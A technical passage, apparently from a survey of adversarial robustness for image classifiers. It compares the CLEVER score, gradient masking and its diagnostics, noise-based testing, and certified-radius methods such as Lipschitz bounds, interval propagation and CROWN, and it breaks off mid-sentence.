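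CLEVER computes 500 batches of 1,024 gradients, or 512,000 gradients, for each input and target class. On a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, one batch took Weng and colleagues 2.9 seconds for the small network MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so 500 batches would take 24 and 74 minutes. ImageNet has 999 rival classes per image, so a full untargeted score for one image on Inception-v3 would have taken about 51 days. They therefore scored each ImageNet image against only three target classes. They also found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score. Even 50 batches require 51,200 gradients, while the CW attack in the same study ran for 1,000 iterations per ImageNet image. CLEVER was meant to give a score that doesn't depend on how good today's attacks are, not to be fast.

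### Why extreme value theory

The largest norm in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and usually falls short of it. Using it directly would make L too small and the score too large, by an unknown amount. Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. Take the largest of n independent draws, then shift and rescale it suitably as n grows. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem says that if its distribution settles into a limit that isn't concentrated on a single point, the limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper endpoint:

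P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

Here a is the upper endpoint, b the spread and c the shape. The fitted a depends on how the batch maxima cluster below the endpoint, so it can be larger than every norm in the sample.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the reverse Weibull distribution that CLEVER assumes, because the maxima of some bounded quantities follow the Gumbel family instead. Weng and colleagues checked the assumption with a standard goodness-of-fit test, which failed to reject it for at least 93% of images in every setting. But that test compares the fitted curve with the sampled maxima, while the score depends on an endpoint beyond them.

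ReLU networks raise a further problem. The CLEVER paper's appendix proves that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, at most one per linear piece. Once the batches are large enough to hit the steepest piece every time, all the maxima are identical and the theorem no longer applies. In the running example, all 500 maxima equal 1, so there is no spread to fit a distribution to. Large networks have so many pieces that the norms look continuous, so the fit may be a fair approximation for them.

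The accuracy of the estimate depends on the network. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) used a solver to find the true L for networks with a few dozen neurons. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the plain sampled maximum was 42% too low and CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low, so the extrapolation corrected only a small part of the error and took about 60 times as long. An L that is 37% too low makes the score 59% too high. On synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, which makes the score 22% too low.

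*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) found much better agreement, with CLEVER's estimates averaging about 1% below those of a method with proved error bounds. But there were outliers. For one network, CLEVER estimated L at about 127 after training epoch 251 and below 4 at all other epochs. The method with proved bounds showed that the 127 was wrong, which could not have been determined using CLEVER alone.

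### The 2018 tests

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attack distances on eight small networks and three ImageNet models. The table gives their average ℓ2 results for untargeted attacks on the small networks. Defensive distillation retrains a network on the softened probabilities of another, and bounded ReLU caps each neuron's output.

| Network | CW attack distance | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
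| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, plain CNN | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| MNIST, CNN with distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| MNIST, CNN with bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, plain CNN | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The rankings only weakly support the paper's conclusion that CLEVER matches the attacks well. On MNIST, the plain CNN is the most fragile of the four networks by CLEVER score but the second most robust under the CW attack. CLEVER orders four of the six pairs of networks the same way as the attack (τ = 0.33), and a random ordering would do at least that well three times in eight. On CIFAR-10, it orders five pairs the same way (τ = 0.67). In ℓ∞, τ against an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method is 0.33 on both datasets,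 although three of the MNIST attack distances are within 2% of each other, so their order means little.

CLEVER sometimes fails as a lower bound. Its average ℓ2 score exceeds the average distance found by the CW attack in five of the 33 combinations of network and target class. For the MNIST network with bounded ReLU and the least likely class as target, CLEVER averages 3.312 and the attack 2.349. The worst case is the one-layer CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as target, where CLEVER averages 0.599 and the attack 0.262.

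On Inception-v3, CLEVER exceeds the ℓ2 distance of the CW attack for 25% of images when the target is the least likely class and for 15% when it is the runner-up class. On MobileNet and ResNet-50, it does so for at most 4% of images. These are minimum error rates, because a score between the robust radius and the attack distance is also wrong. Weng and colleagues point out that most of the Inception-v3 excesses are small, which matters for a rough estimate but not for a guarantee. In ℓ∞, no ImageNet score exceeds the attack distance, but the scores are several times smaller than the distances, so they had more room for error before exceeding them.

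Some newer papers use the name "CLEVER" for measures other than the original score. Zhang and colleagues use it for an estimate of a gradient norm, so lower values indicate more robustness, the reverse of the original. Their version ranks their four CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as their Fisher information score, so it agrees no better with the attack results. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses the name for an average distance that reflects how tightly a class's samples cluster.

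### Goodfellow's staircase

Soon after the CLEVER paper came out, Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A security guarantee needs a true lower bound, and CLEVER only estimates one.

Goodfellow's counterexample applies a staircase function, h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, to the input of a fragile network g. The function rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255 this barely affects the network's output, since ordinary digital images already have only 256 levels. But h is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient of g(h(x)) at a random point is zero with probability 1.

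In the running example with 255 steps per unit, the input 0.2 is exactly 51/255, so rounding doesn't change it. The answer still changes at −1, so the robust radius is still 1.2. But every sampled gradient is zero, so dividing the gap by zero gives infinity, and the cap reduces the score to 5, more than four times the radius.

A staircase has jumps and hence no Lipschitz constant, so it falls outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function continuous and brings it within scope. If each ramp takes up a billionth of its step, its slope is a billion, but 512,000 samples have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting a ramp on the sloped part of the running example. CLEVER almost certainly returns 5 again. The true L is now a billion, so the correct Lipschitz bound is a billionth, which is valid but too small to be useful.

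Goodfellow also argued that the theory never strictly applies on a real computer, because finite precision turns every function into a series of flat steps. The gradient of a saturated sigmoid unit, whose output has flattened near 0 or 1, can round to exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning of this, so a user can't tell whether a high score comes from a robust model or a numerical failure.

### What the authors' reply repairs

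Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their own network works, and that these designers can avoid the problem in three ways.

One remedy is to take gradients of the logits, as CLEVER always does, so that a saturated softmax cannot reduce them to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this problem in classifiers that read marks on voting ballots, where two kinds of trained network gave attacks gradients of exactly zero. The networks' outputs were often exactly 0 and 1, and the paper attributes the zero gradients to floating-point arithmetic. A modified version of AutoAttack's logit-based loss solved the problem. Using logits does not help when the saturated unit is deep inside the network, which is the case Goodfellow described.

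Another argument in the reply is that CLEVER samples many random points, so it is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients around the input. This is plausible for local masking, and it is how CLEVER escapes the flat stretch in the running example. Sampling does not help against a staircase function, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

For staircases, Weng and colleagues run the function as usual on the forward pass but treat its derivative as 1 on the backward pass, since h(x) is close to x. The running example then scores 1 again. They tested the method on a 121-layer ImageNet network with gradients masked by either JPEG compression or a reduction in colour depth from 8 bits to 3. The scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the unprotected network, so the masking no longer inflated them.

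That is an improvement, but the repaired score describes a smoothed version of the network. Cutting the colour depth to 3 bits maps a pixel value of 32 (out of 255) to 32 and a value of 31 to 0, so an attacker who lowers that pixel from 32 to 31 changes the network's input by 32. Using a derivative of 1 ignores this amplification, so the score may exceed the true radius. The paper does not report separate attack distances for the transformed networks, which would show whether it does.

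The reply works for a designer who knows which layer hides the gradient and has a close substitute for that layer. It doesn't help with networks whose training produced misleading gradients, and it doesn't add a warning when gradients are misleading. Weng and colleagues left little to dispute on the central point when they wrote in their 2018 paper on certified bounds that CLEVER's lower bound comes "without certificates". That paper replaces the sampled L with a proven upper limit, as the next section explains.

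*On Extensions of CLEVER* also adds a second-order score, which uses the curvature formula from the previous section with the largest curvature in the ball, again estimated by sampling. This score doesn't apply to ReLU networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations and the least likely class as target, the first-order score averaged 0.057, the second-order score 0.051 and the CW distance 0.310. The second-order score was larger than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class and for 24% when the target was random.

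### How gradient masking hides weaknesses

The staircase is one case of gradient masking, and defences have often relied on masking without their designers noticing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven depended on masking, which took three forms:

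- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step without a derivative or is numerically unstable. The remedy is the differentiable stand-in that Weng and colleagues later adopted.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the input or the network, so that one gradient reflects only one random draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws gives the attack a usable direction.
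- Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the input through a long loop of computations, for example to clean it up. Here the attacker changes variables so as to search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged.

With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The four they attacked on CIFAR-10 kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.031. Adversarial training, which didn't mask gradients, kept 47%.

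Masking is an especially serious problem for vulnerability scores because PGD and CLEVER rely on the same backward pass. If that pass returns zeros, PGD has no direction to move in and fails, while CLEVER divides by too small a slope and gives a high score. Both results then wrongly indicate that the model is robust. Researchers who check a gradient score only against gradient attacks would count this agreement as a success for the score. The check needs a reference that doesn't use the model's gradients, or at least evidence that those gradients are sound.

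### Diagnosing a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients beats one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger permitted change doesn't make attacks more successful.

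Each sign is something that couldn't happen if the attack were working. For example, an attack with no size limit should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. The list doesn't cover every case of masking, and people have to remember to run the tests. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated the process with six checks on the attack itself.

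| What goes wrong | Automatic check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | Its norm is zero, or computing it causes an error | Differentiable stand-in |
| The loss is too noisy to follow | It varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws |
| The attack throws away a success | An earlier point fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Return the best point found |
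| The attack stops too soon | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or another step size |
| The attack aims at the wrong model | The result fools a simplified copy but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on size | Another loss |

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. All seven set off at least one check. The defences had kept between 32% and 95% accuracy under their original evaluations, but none kept more than 9% after the repairs. The two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, set off no checks.

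Defensive distillation raised CLEVER scores in 2018, but a distilled network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the loss function used in the attack. Under AutoAttack's improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the distilled MNIST network kept 99% accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.5. When the same attack used a loss computed from the logits, accuracy fell to 0%.

The check for stuck attacks also fired on at least two of the ten images tried for each of the six well-regarded robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested. They concluded that the published accuracies were unreliable. The warning is fair, but an attack that gets stuck during an unlimited search hasn't necessarily missed an adversarial example within 8/255, and the paper doesn't show how far the accuracies would fall. An evaluation that triggers none of the checks could still be flawed. Pintor and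 colleagues compare the checks to software tests, which find known kinds of bugs but can't show that none remain.

Standard tools now include some of this. AutoAttack warns users about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if a gradient-free attack leaves it less accurate than the gradient attacks do.

More recent papers tend to assemble their own tests. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports a median loss-gradient norm of 1.67, which is neither vanishing nor exploding. It also compares the slope that the gradient predicts along ten random directions with the slope measured by moving the input slightly forwards and backwards along each, and finds only small differences. This comparison would detect a staircase-shaped loss if the movement spanned several steps, but it would miss a gradient that is correct at the input and still leads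 the attack to get stuck farther away.

*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and restore an image to remove adversarial changes. For one compressor, an attack that used random noise in place of the gradient did about as well as the original. The gradient had contributed almost nothing, so the apparent robustness probably came from gradient masking. This test takes little computation and would work for almost any gradient attack.

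*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, comes closest to a formal gate because it makes no robustness claim for a model that fails any part of a four-part audit. PGD must succeed when very large changes are allowed, and it must beat a random change. A gradient-free attack must not beat PGD, and the loss must not fall as the permitted change grows. All 50 model runs passed, but each was audited on only one example. The last condition was also almost certain to hold, because the paper carries the best change found at each size over to all larger sizes. Without this carry-over, the loss rose steadily in only 35 of 40 distinct runs.

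*Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. It also describes two recent sources of masking. Certain settings of TRADES, a popular adversarial training method, can make a model look more robust than it is, and defences that clean images with a diffusion model have given attackers incorrect gradients.

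### Random noise and worst-case changes

When gradients are bad, you can instead add random noise to the input and check whether the answer changes. This measures something different from a gradient, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, as the previous section showed. In 3,072 dimensions, noise of a given length typically moves the input only 1/55 of that length along any one direction.

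Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes and used a gradient attack to find a small successful change for each image. For each image where the attack succeeded, they sampled 2,000 random changes from a ball several times as large as the successful attack. They then counted the images for which at least one random change altered the answer. They also tested two pretrained ImageNet networks at the largest size. The results below are for test and validation images, with medians over class pairs for the first three datasets.

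| Dataset | Noise up to 2× the attack | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | – | – | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 2,000 tries with noise twice the size of a known attack failed to reveal the weakness in more than 99% of the images that had one. Someone who tested only with noise would have judged these networks very stable.

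Sutton and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance r and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius s in d dimensions, then

chance that one draw crosses the boundary ≤ ½ · (1 − r²/s²)^(d/2)

The chance shrinks exponentially as d grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to ten times the radius, it is at most about 1 in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should almost never succeed. In the experiment they succeeded for 41% of images, which a flat boundary at the attack distance can't fully explain. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack overestimated the radius. If the true radius were half the attack distance, the limit would rise to about 1 in 100 per draw, and 2,000 draws could easily succeed.

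On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large amounts of added noise barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack and greatly lowered their accuracy. Randomized smoothing, covered in a later section, instead replaces the classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input and proves a radius within which the vote won't change.

CLEVER falls between a noise test and a worst-case search because it picks points at random but uses the gradient norm at each one to measure the slope in the steepest direction. Weng and colleagues showed the benefit by comparing CLEVER with an older method that estimates L from the slopes between pairs of random points. For the plain CIFAR-10 CNN and the least likely class, the older method gave an average ℓ2 score of 2.63, about three times the CW distance of 0.836, while CLEVER gave 0.156. The older method's slopes were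 far too shallow because the line between two random points almost never runs in the steepest direction.

Choosing points at random still has a drawback, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies next to its surface. Of 512,000 points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 in 3,072 dimensions, only about two will be within 4.98 of the centre. The untargeted CW attack on the same CNN succeeded at an average distance of 0.195. CLEVER therefore takes its gradients from heavily noised images, about 25 times as far from the original image as the attack's average distance. A steep slope close to the original raises the estimate only if slopes far away happen to be as steep.

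## Certified radii from bounds on the network

CLEVER divides the gap between two class scores by an estimate of the gap's steepest slope near the input. The result can exceed the robust radius because sampling may miss the steepest slope. Dividing by a proven upper bound on the slope instead gives a certified radius. But proven bounds tend to be much too high, so the certified radii are often far smaller than the robust radius.

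### Where the √2 comes from

Let F(x) be the list of logits, and let L be an upper bound on the network's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, so that

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

The gap between the predicted class and a rival is the dot product of F(x) with a vector that has a 1 for the predicted class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change δ can therefore shrink the gap by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The answer can't change while every gap stays positive, and the smallest gap is the logit margin m(x), so

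certified radius = m(x) / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 5 and L = 10, the certified radius is about 0.35. Brau and colleagues generalize the bound to changes measured in ℓp by replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This factor is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1, provided L is measured in the same norm as the change.

Like the ratio score, the certified radius doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so it is easier to compare between models than the raw margin. Within one model, though, a global L divides every margin by the same number, so the certified radius adds a guarantee for each input but ranks the inputs' fragility in the same order as the logit margin.

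### The product of layer norms

The simplest way to get L is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a linear layer, the largest stretch is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its factor is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid L for a plain ReLU network.

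Other activations have their own factors, and errors in them multiply across layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* corrects the sigmoid's factor from 1, the value used in earlier work, to 1/4. In a network with five sigmoid layers, this correction makes the product 1,024 times smaller.

In the running example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x + 1, x). Its weights are (1, 1), with norm √2. The last layer subtracts the second ReLU from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), also with norm √2. The product of the two norms is 2. The output g is already the gap between the classes, so no further factor of √2 is needed, and the certified radius at x = 0.2 is 1/2 = 0.5. The robust radius at that point is 1.2.

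The product is too large because it is correct only when each layer is most sensitive to the changes that the previous layer amplifies most. Here the first layer moves both neurons in the same direction, while the last layer responds most when they move in opposite directions. The slope is never 2. It is 0 when both ReLUs are on, because the two movements cancel, and 1 when only the first is on.

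Deep networks have such a mismatch at every layer, and the errors multiply. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compared bounds on networks with random weights. For one with 25 layers of 60 neurons, the product was 106,596. LipSDP, which analyses all the layers together, gave a global bound of 7.9 for the same network. It solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. This took about seven minutes, though the network has only 1,500 neurons, and the running time grows quickly with depth.

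### Local bounds

Certifying one input only requires a bound on the network's gradient near that input. Fast-Lip, from the 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues on certified bounds, first finds which ReLUs stay on or off throughout a ball around the input. ReLUs that stay on have slope 1, and those that stay off have slope 0. Fast-Lip assigns the rest, called unstable, the full range from 0 to 1. It then combines these ranges layer by layer to get a proven bound on the gradient anywhere in the ball.

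In the running example, a ball of radius 1 around 0.2 runs from −0.8 to 1.2. The first ReLU is always on and the second is unstable, so the slope lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1. With L = 1, the certified radius is 1, twice the radius from the layer-norm product. CLEVER also gave a radius of 1 here, but without a proof.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines local slopes with the semidefinite approach. At each layer, it performs three steps:

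1. It multiplies a proven limit on each neuron's sensitivity by the radius of the ball, which gives the range of values that the neuron can receive.
2. It finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function over that range.
3. It chooses a set of multipliers for the layer, either by solving a small semidefinite program or with a faster formula, and passes a matrix summarising all the layers so far to the next one.

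The matrix left after the last step gives L. The method handles one layer at a time, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to depth.

A smaller ball can give a much tighter Lipschitz bound. For a random network with five layers, the product of the layer norms was 67. The most accurate version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local gave a bound of 12.2 for a ball of radius 5 and 1.6 for a ball of radius 1/5. At radius 1/625 the bound was 0.235, which equals the gradient norm at the centre, so it could not be any lower. But the method is not always tighter than a global one. On a random network with 20 layers of 60 neurons, it gave 3.8 for a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP gave 1.6 for all inputs. ECLipsE-Gen-Local handles the layers one at a time, which can lose more precision than the local information gains.

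As with CLEVER, the certificate can't exceed the ball's radius, so a small ball limits it. But a large ball makes L too high. Xu and Sivaranjani therefore tried eight ball sizes for each input and kept the largest certificate.

### The experiment on handwritten digits

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested whether networks with smaller bounds are more resistant to attack. They trained two MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. They trained one conventionally and the other with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the input. Both reached at least 98% accuracy. The table compares the average local bound at 20 randomly sampled points with the failure rate on the test set under a 40-step PGD attack in ℓ2.

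| Radius | L, conventional | L, penalised | Failures, conventional | Failures, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The penalised network has the lower bound and the lower failure rate at every size. This is encouraging, but it compares only two networks, and the penalty acts directly on the slopes that L limits. The gap between the bounds also doesn't match the gap between the failure rates. At 1/256, the conventional network's bound is more than twice as high, yet the failure rates are almost equal. At 1/2, the bounds differ by only a quarter, but the conventional network fails more than twice as often.

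For the penalised network, the certified radii averaged 0.0122, against 0.0020 with the layer-norm product, which is the 6.14-fold improvement that the paper reports. Most of this improvement doesn't come from local information. At radius 1/2, the bound was 59.96 at all 20 points, so it didn't depend on the individual input, but it was already 3.9 times lower than the layer-norm product of 236.4. Using smaller balls contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6.

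Even the improved certified radii are small compared with the radii the attack results suggest. With L = 59.96, a digit would need a logit margin of more than 42 for a certified radius of 0.5, but PGD with perturbations of that size failed to fool the network on about 96% of the test images.

The cap also affects the ranking. Eight of the 20 certificates equal the radius of one of the balls tried, so they form two groups of ties. One point has a margin 19% larger than another's, but both have a certified radius of 1/64. A finer set of ball sizes would separate them.

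### Interval propagation

A verifier can also bound the class scores directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Interval propagation starts with the range of values each input component can take under a perturbation of size up to ε, and carries these ranges through the layers to get a range for every logit. To compute a neuron's lower bound, it combines the lower ends of the inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of those with negative weights. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above every other class's range, no perturbation of size up to ε can change the prediction. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

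For the running example at 0.2, the input range is 0.2 − ε to 0.2 + ε. As long as ε is at most 1.2, the first ReLU is at least 1.2 − ε, and the second is at most 0.2 + ε. The lower bound on their difference is

(1.2 − ε) − (0.2 + ε) = 1 − 2ε

This is positive for ε below 0.5, so interval propagation certifies 0.5, the same as the layer-norm product. It underestimates the true radius because it combines the first ReLU's minimum, at the left end of the range, with the second's maximum, at the right end, and no single input produces both. In a deep network, the same neurons contribute to many later ones, and interval propagation treats them as independent each time, which widens the ranges at every layer.

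### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation, the method behind CROWN and its successors, keeps track of how the neurons depend on the input. It takes the same three things as interval propagation and returns a linear function of the input that is never above the true score gap. Stable ReLUs are already linear. For an unstable ReLU whose input z ranges from l to u, with l below 0 and u above it, Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, give the two lines that enclose it:

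c · z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope c can be anything from 0 to 1. Working back from the output, the verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with the lower line if it raises the gap and with the upper line if it lowers it. The result has the form A·x + b, and its minimum within distance ε is

A·x + b − ε · ‖A‖q

This is the formula for a linear classifier again, with the dual norm of A.

In the running example with ε = 1, the first ReLU is on throughout and equals x + 1. The second receives values from −0.8 to 1.2, so its upper line is 0.6x + 0.48. Subtracting this line from x + 1 gives a lower limit on the gap of 0.4x + 0.52, which is 0.6 at x = 0.2. Moving x by 1 can lower this limit by at most 0.4, so the gap is at least 0.2. The same calculation gives 1.2 − ε for any ε between 0.2 and 1.2, so the method certifies the full robust radius of 1.2.

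It is exact here because the upper line touches the ReLU at the ends of the range, and the lowest value of g is at one of those ends. Other questions about the same network expose the error. For x between −1.3 and 1.7, g never exceeds 1. Interval propagation gives an upper limit of 2.7. With the best choice of c, linear relaxation gives

(0.9x + 1.17) − 0.9x = 1.17

which is much closer but still too high. The looseness grows with the number of unstable ReLUs and the width of their ranges. Larger perturbations increase both, and so does depth, because loose ranges in one layer leave more ReLUs unstable in the next. When the lower limit on the gap is negative, the verifier can only answer "unknown".

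### Branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound resolves the unknown cases by picking an unstable ReLU and treating the inputs where it is on separately from those where it is off. The ReLU is linear on each part, so the relaxation tightens. If a part is still undecided, the verifier splits another ReLU within it. In the example above, splitting the second ReLU is enough to lower the limit from 1.17 to the true maximum of 1. For x above 0, both ReLUs are on and g is exactly 1. For x below 0, the second ReLU is off and the upper line for the first reaches 1 at x = 0.

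This procedure is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the answer safe or finds an adversarial example. But each split can double the number of cases. The tighter the bounds, the more of these cases they eliminate early.

| Method | What it returns | Main source of failure | Certified radius in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-norm product | One L for all inputs | Ignores whether the layers' sensitive directions line up | 0.5 |
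| Local Lipschitz bound | An L for one ball | Loose in large balls, capped in small ones | 1 |
| Interval propagation | A range for each score | Treats neurons as independent | 0.5 |
| Linear relaxation | A linear limit on the gap | Replaces unstable ReLUs with lines | 1.2 |
| Branch-and-bound | A proof, a counterexample or a timeout | Too many cases to split | 1.2 |

The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and tunes the slopes of the lower lines. It won the 2026 neural network verification competition, but its success depends heavily on whether training made the network easy to verify. Han and Kim used it, with a limit of 300 seconds, on networks with ordinary adversarial training. One of these, ConvHuge, had 17 million parameters, and 17% of its neurons were unstable. The tool proved this network robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2/255 on only 0.2% of the images.

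### From yes-or-no checks to a radius

These verifiers check one perturbation size at a time, so finding a radius takes a series of checks. Binary search works because a prediction that is safe at one size is also safe at every smaller size. The perturbation size of a successful attack can serve as the starting upper limit.

In the running example, an attack succeeds at distance 1.7, so the robust radius lies between 0 and 1.7. A complete verifier then gives these answers:

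| Size checked | Result | Radius lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Safe | 0.85 and 1.7 |
| 1.275 | Not safe | 0.85 and 1.275 |
| 1.063 | Safe | 1.063 and 1.275 |
| 1.169 | Safe | 1.169 and 1.275 |
| 1.222 | Not safe | 1.169 and 1.222 |

After five checks, the certified radius is 1.169 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.053. Each further check halves it.

An incomplete verifier or a timeout complicates the search, because a result of "unknown" doesn't lower the upper limit. The user can still move to a smaller size and report the largest one that passed. That is a valid certified radius, but it depends on the tool, the hardware and the time limit as well as the network. Ten checks with a limit of 300 seconds each can take 50 minutes for one image. Sizes just below the robust radius are usually the hardest to check, since a loose bound is enough at much smaller sizes and an attack often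 succeeds quickly at larger ones.

### What looseness does to a ranking

A large certified radius proves that the answer is stable, but a small one may mean either that the input is fragile or that the bound is loose. Suppose image A has a robust radius of 0.30 and a certified radius of 0.25, while image B has a robust radius of 1.00 and a certified radius of 0.20. Ranking by certified radius makes B look more fragile, although altering its answer takes a perturbation more than three times as large.

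An attack that succeeds just above a small certified radius confirms that the input is fragile, but a failed attack leaves the question open.

The same problem affects comparisons of models. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be hard to fool without there being any way to prove it, and that a model that is easy to certify can still have tiny margins. Han and Kim's results show how much attacked and certified accuracy can differ. They measured the first with PGD, using 100 steps and 100 restarts, and the second with α,β-CROWN. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 2/255. Certified training minimises a loss that includes proven worst-case bounds, while adversarial training uses only the input changes that an attack finds.

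| Network and training | Unaltered images | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvHuge, adversarial | 89.6% | 74.1% | 0.2% |
| ConvBig, adversarial | 86.8% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| CNN-B, adversarial | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN-B, certified (MTL-IBP) | 71.5% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| CNN-B, certified (CTBench) | 71.0% | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| ConvHuge, grafted | 68.9% | 55.8% | 51.4% |
| CNN-B, certified (IBP) | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% |

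Attacked accuracy falls at every step down the table, but the top two networks have the lowest certified accuracy. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is −0.52, so they order most pairs of the seven networks differently. The certified figures come from the first 1,000 test images, so small differences such as 57.0% against 58.3% are unreliable, but the large reversals far exceed the sampling error.

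True robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The gap between them is only about two percentage points for the IBP network, but it covers almost the whole range from 0% to 74% for the adversarially trained ConvHuge. Adversarial training has held up well under strong attacks, and Marro and Lombardi found that such attacks give radii close to the exact ones on small networks. ConvHuge is therefore probably more robust than the IBP network, although nobody has proved it.

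The grafted version of ConvHuge shows why certified accuracy can rise without any gain in resistance to attack. Han and Kim replaced selected ReLUs with straight lines with learned slopes, and added a loss term that discourages the remaining ReLUs from being unstable. The share of unstable neurons fell from 17% to 1.2%, which made the network much easier to verify, and certified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 51.4%. But accuracy under attack fell from 74.1% to 55.8%, which suggests that the network became easier to fool.

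Local Lipschitz bounds can also rank networks in the opposite order from their accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained CNN-B has an ℓ∞ bound of 66, compared with 21 for the version trained with IBP, but it is more accurate under attack (63.0% compared with 51.8%).

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can widen further at larger perturbations. On CNN-B at 8/255, an earlier grafting method has 31.3% accuracy under attack and 4.7% certified accuracy. Han and Kim's method raises certified accuracy to 21.4%, while accuracy under attack falls to 29.6%.

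Which ranking to use depends on the purpose. A guarantee can rest only on what the verifier proved, and the certified networks are clearly better for that. But certified accuracy could be a badly misleading guide to which network is harder to attack when the networks were trained in different ways.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Some designers avoid loose bounds by building a network whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance. Most make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The product of the layer limits is then 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Computing the radius takes one run of the network and no separate verifier.

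Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose the limit on a weight matrix W:

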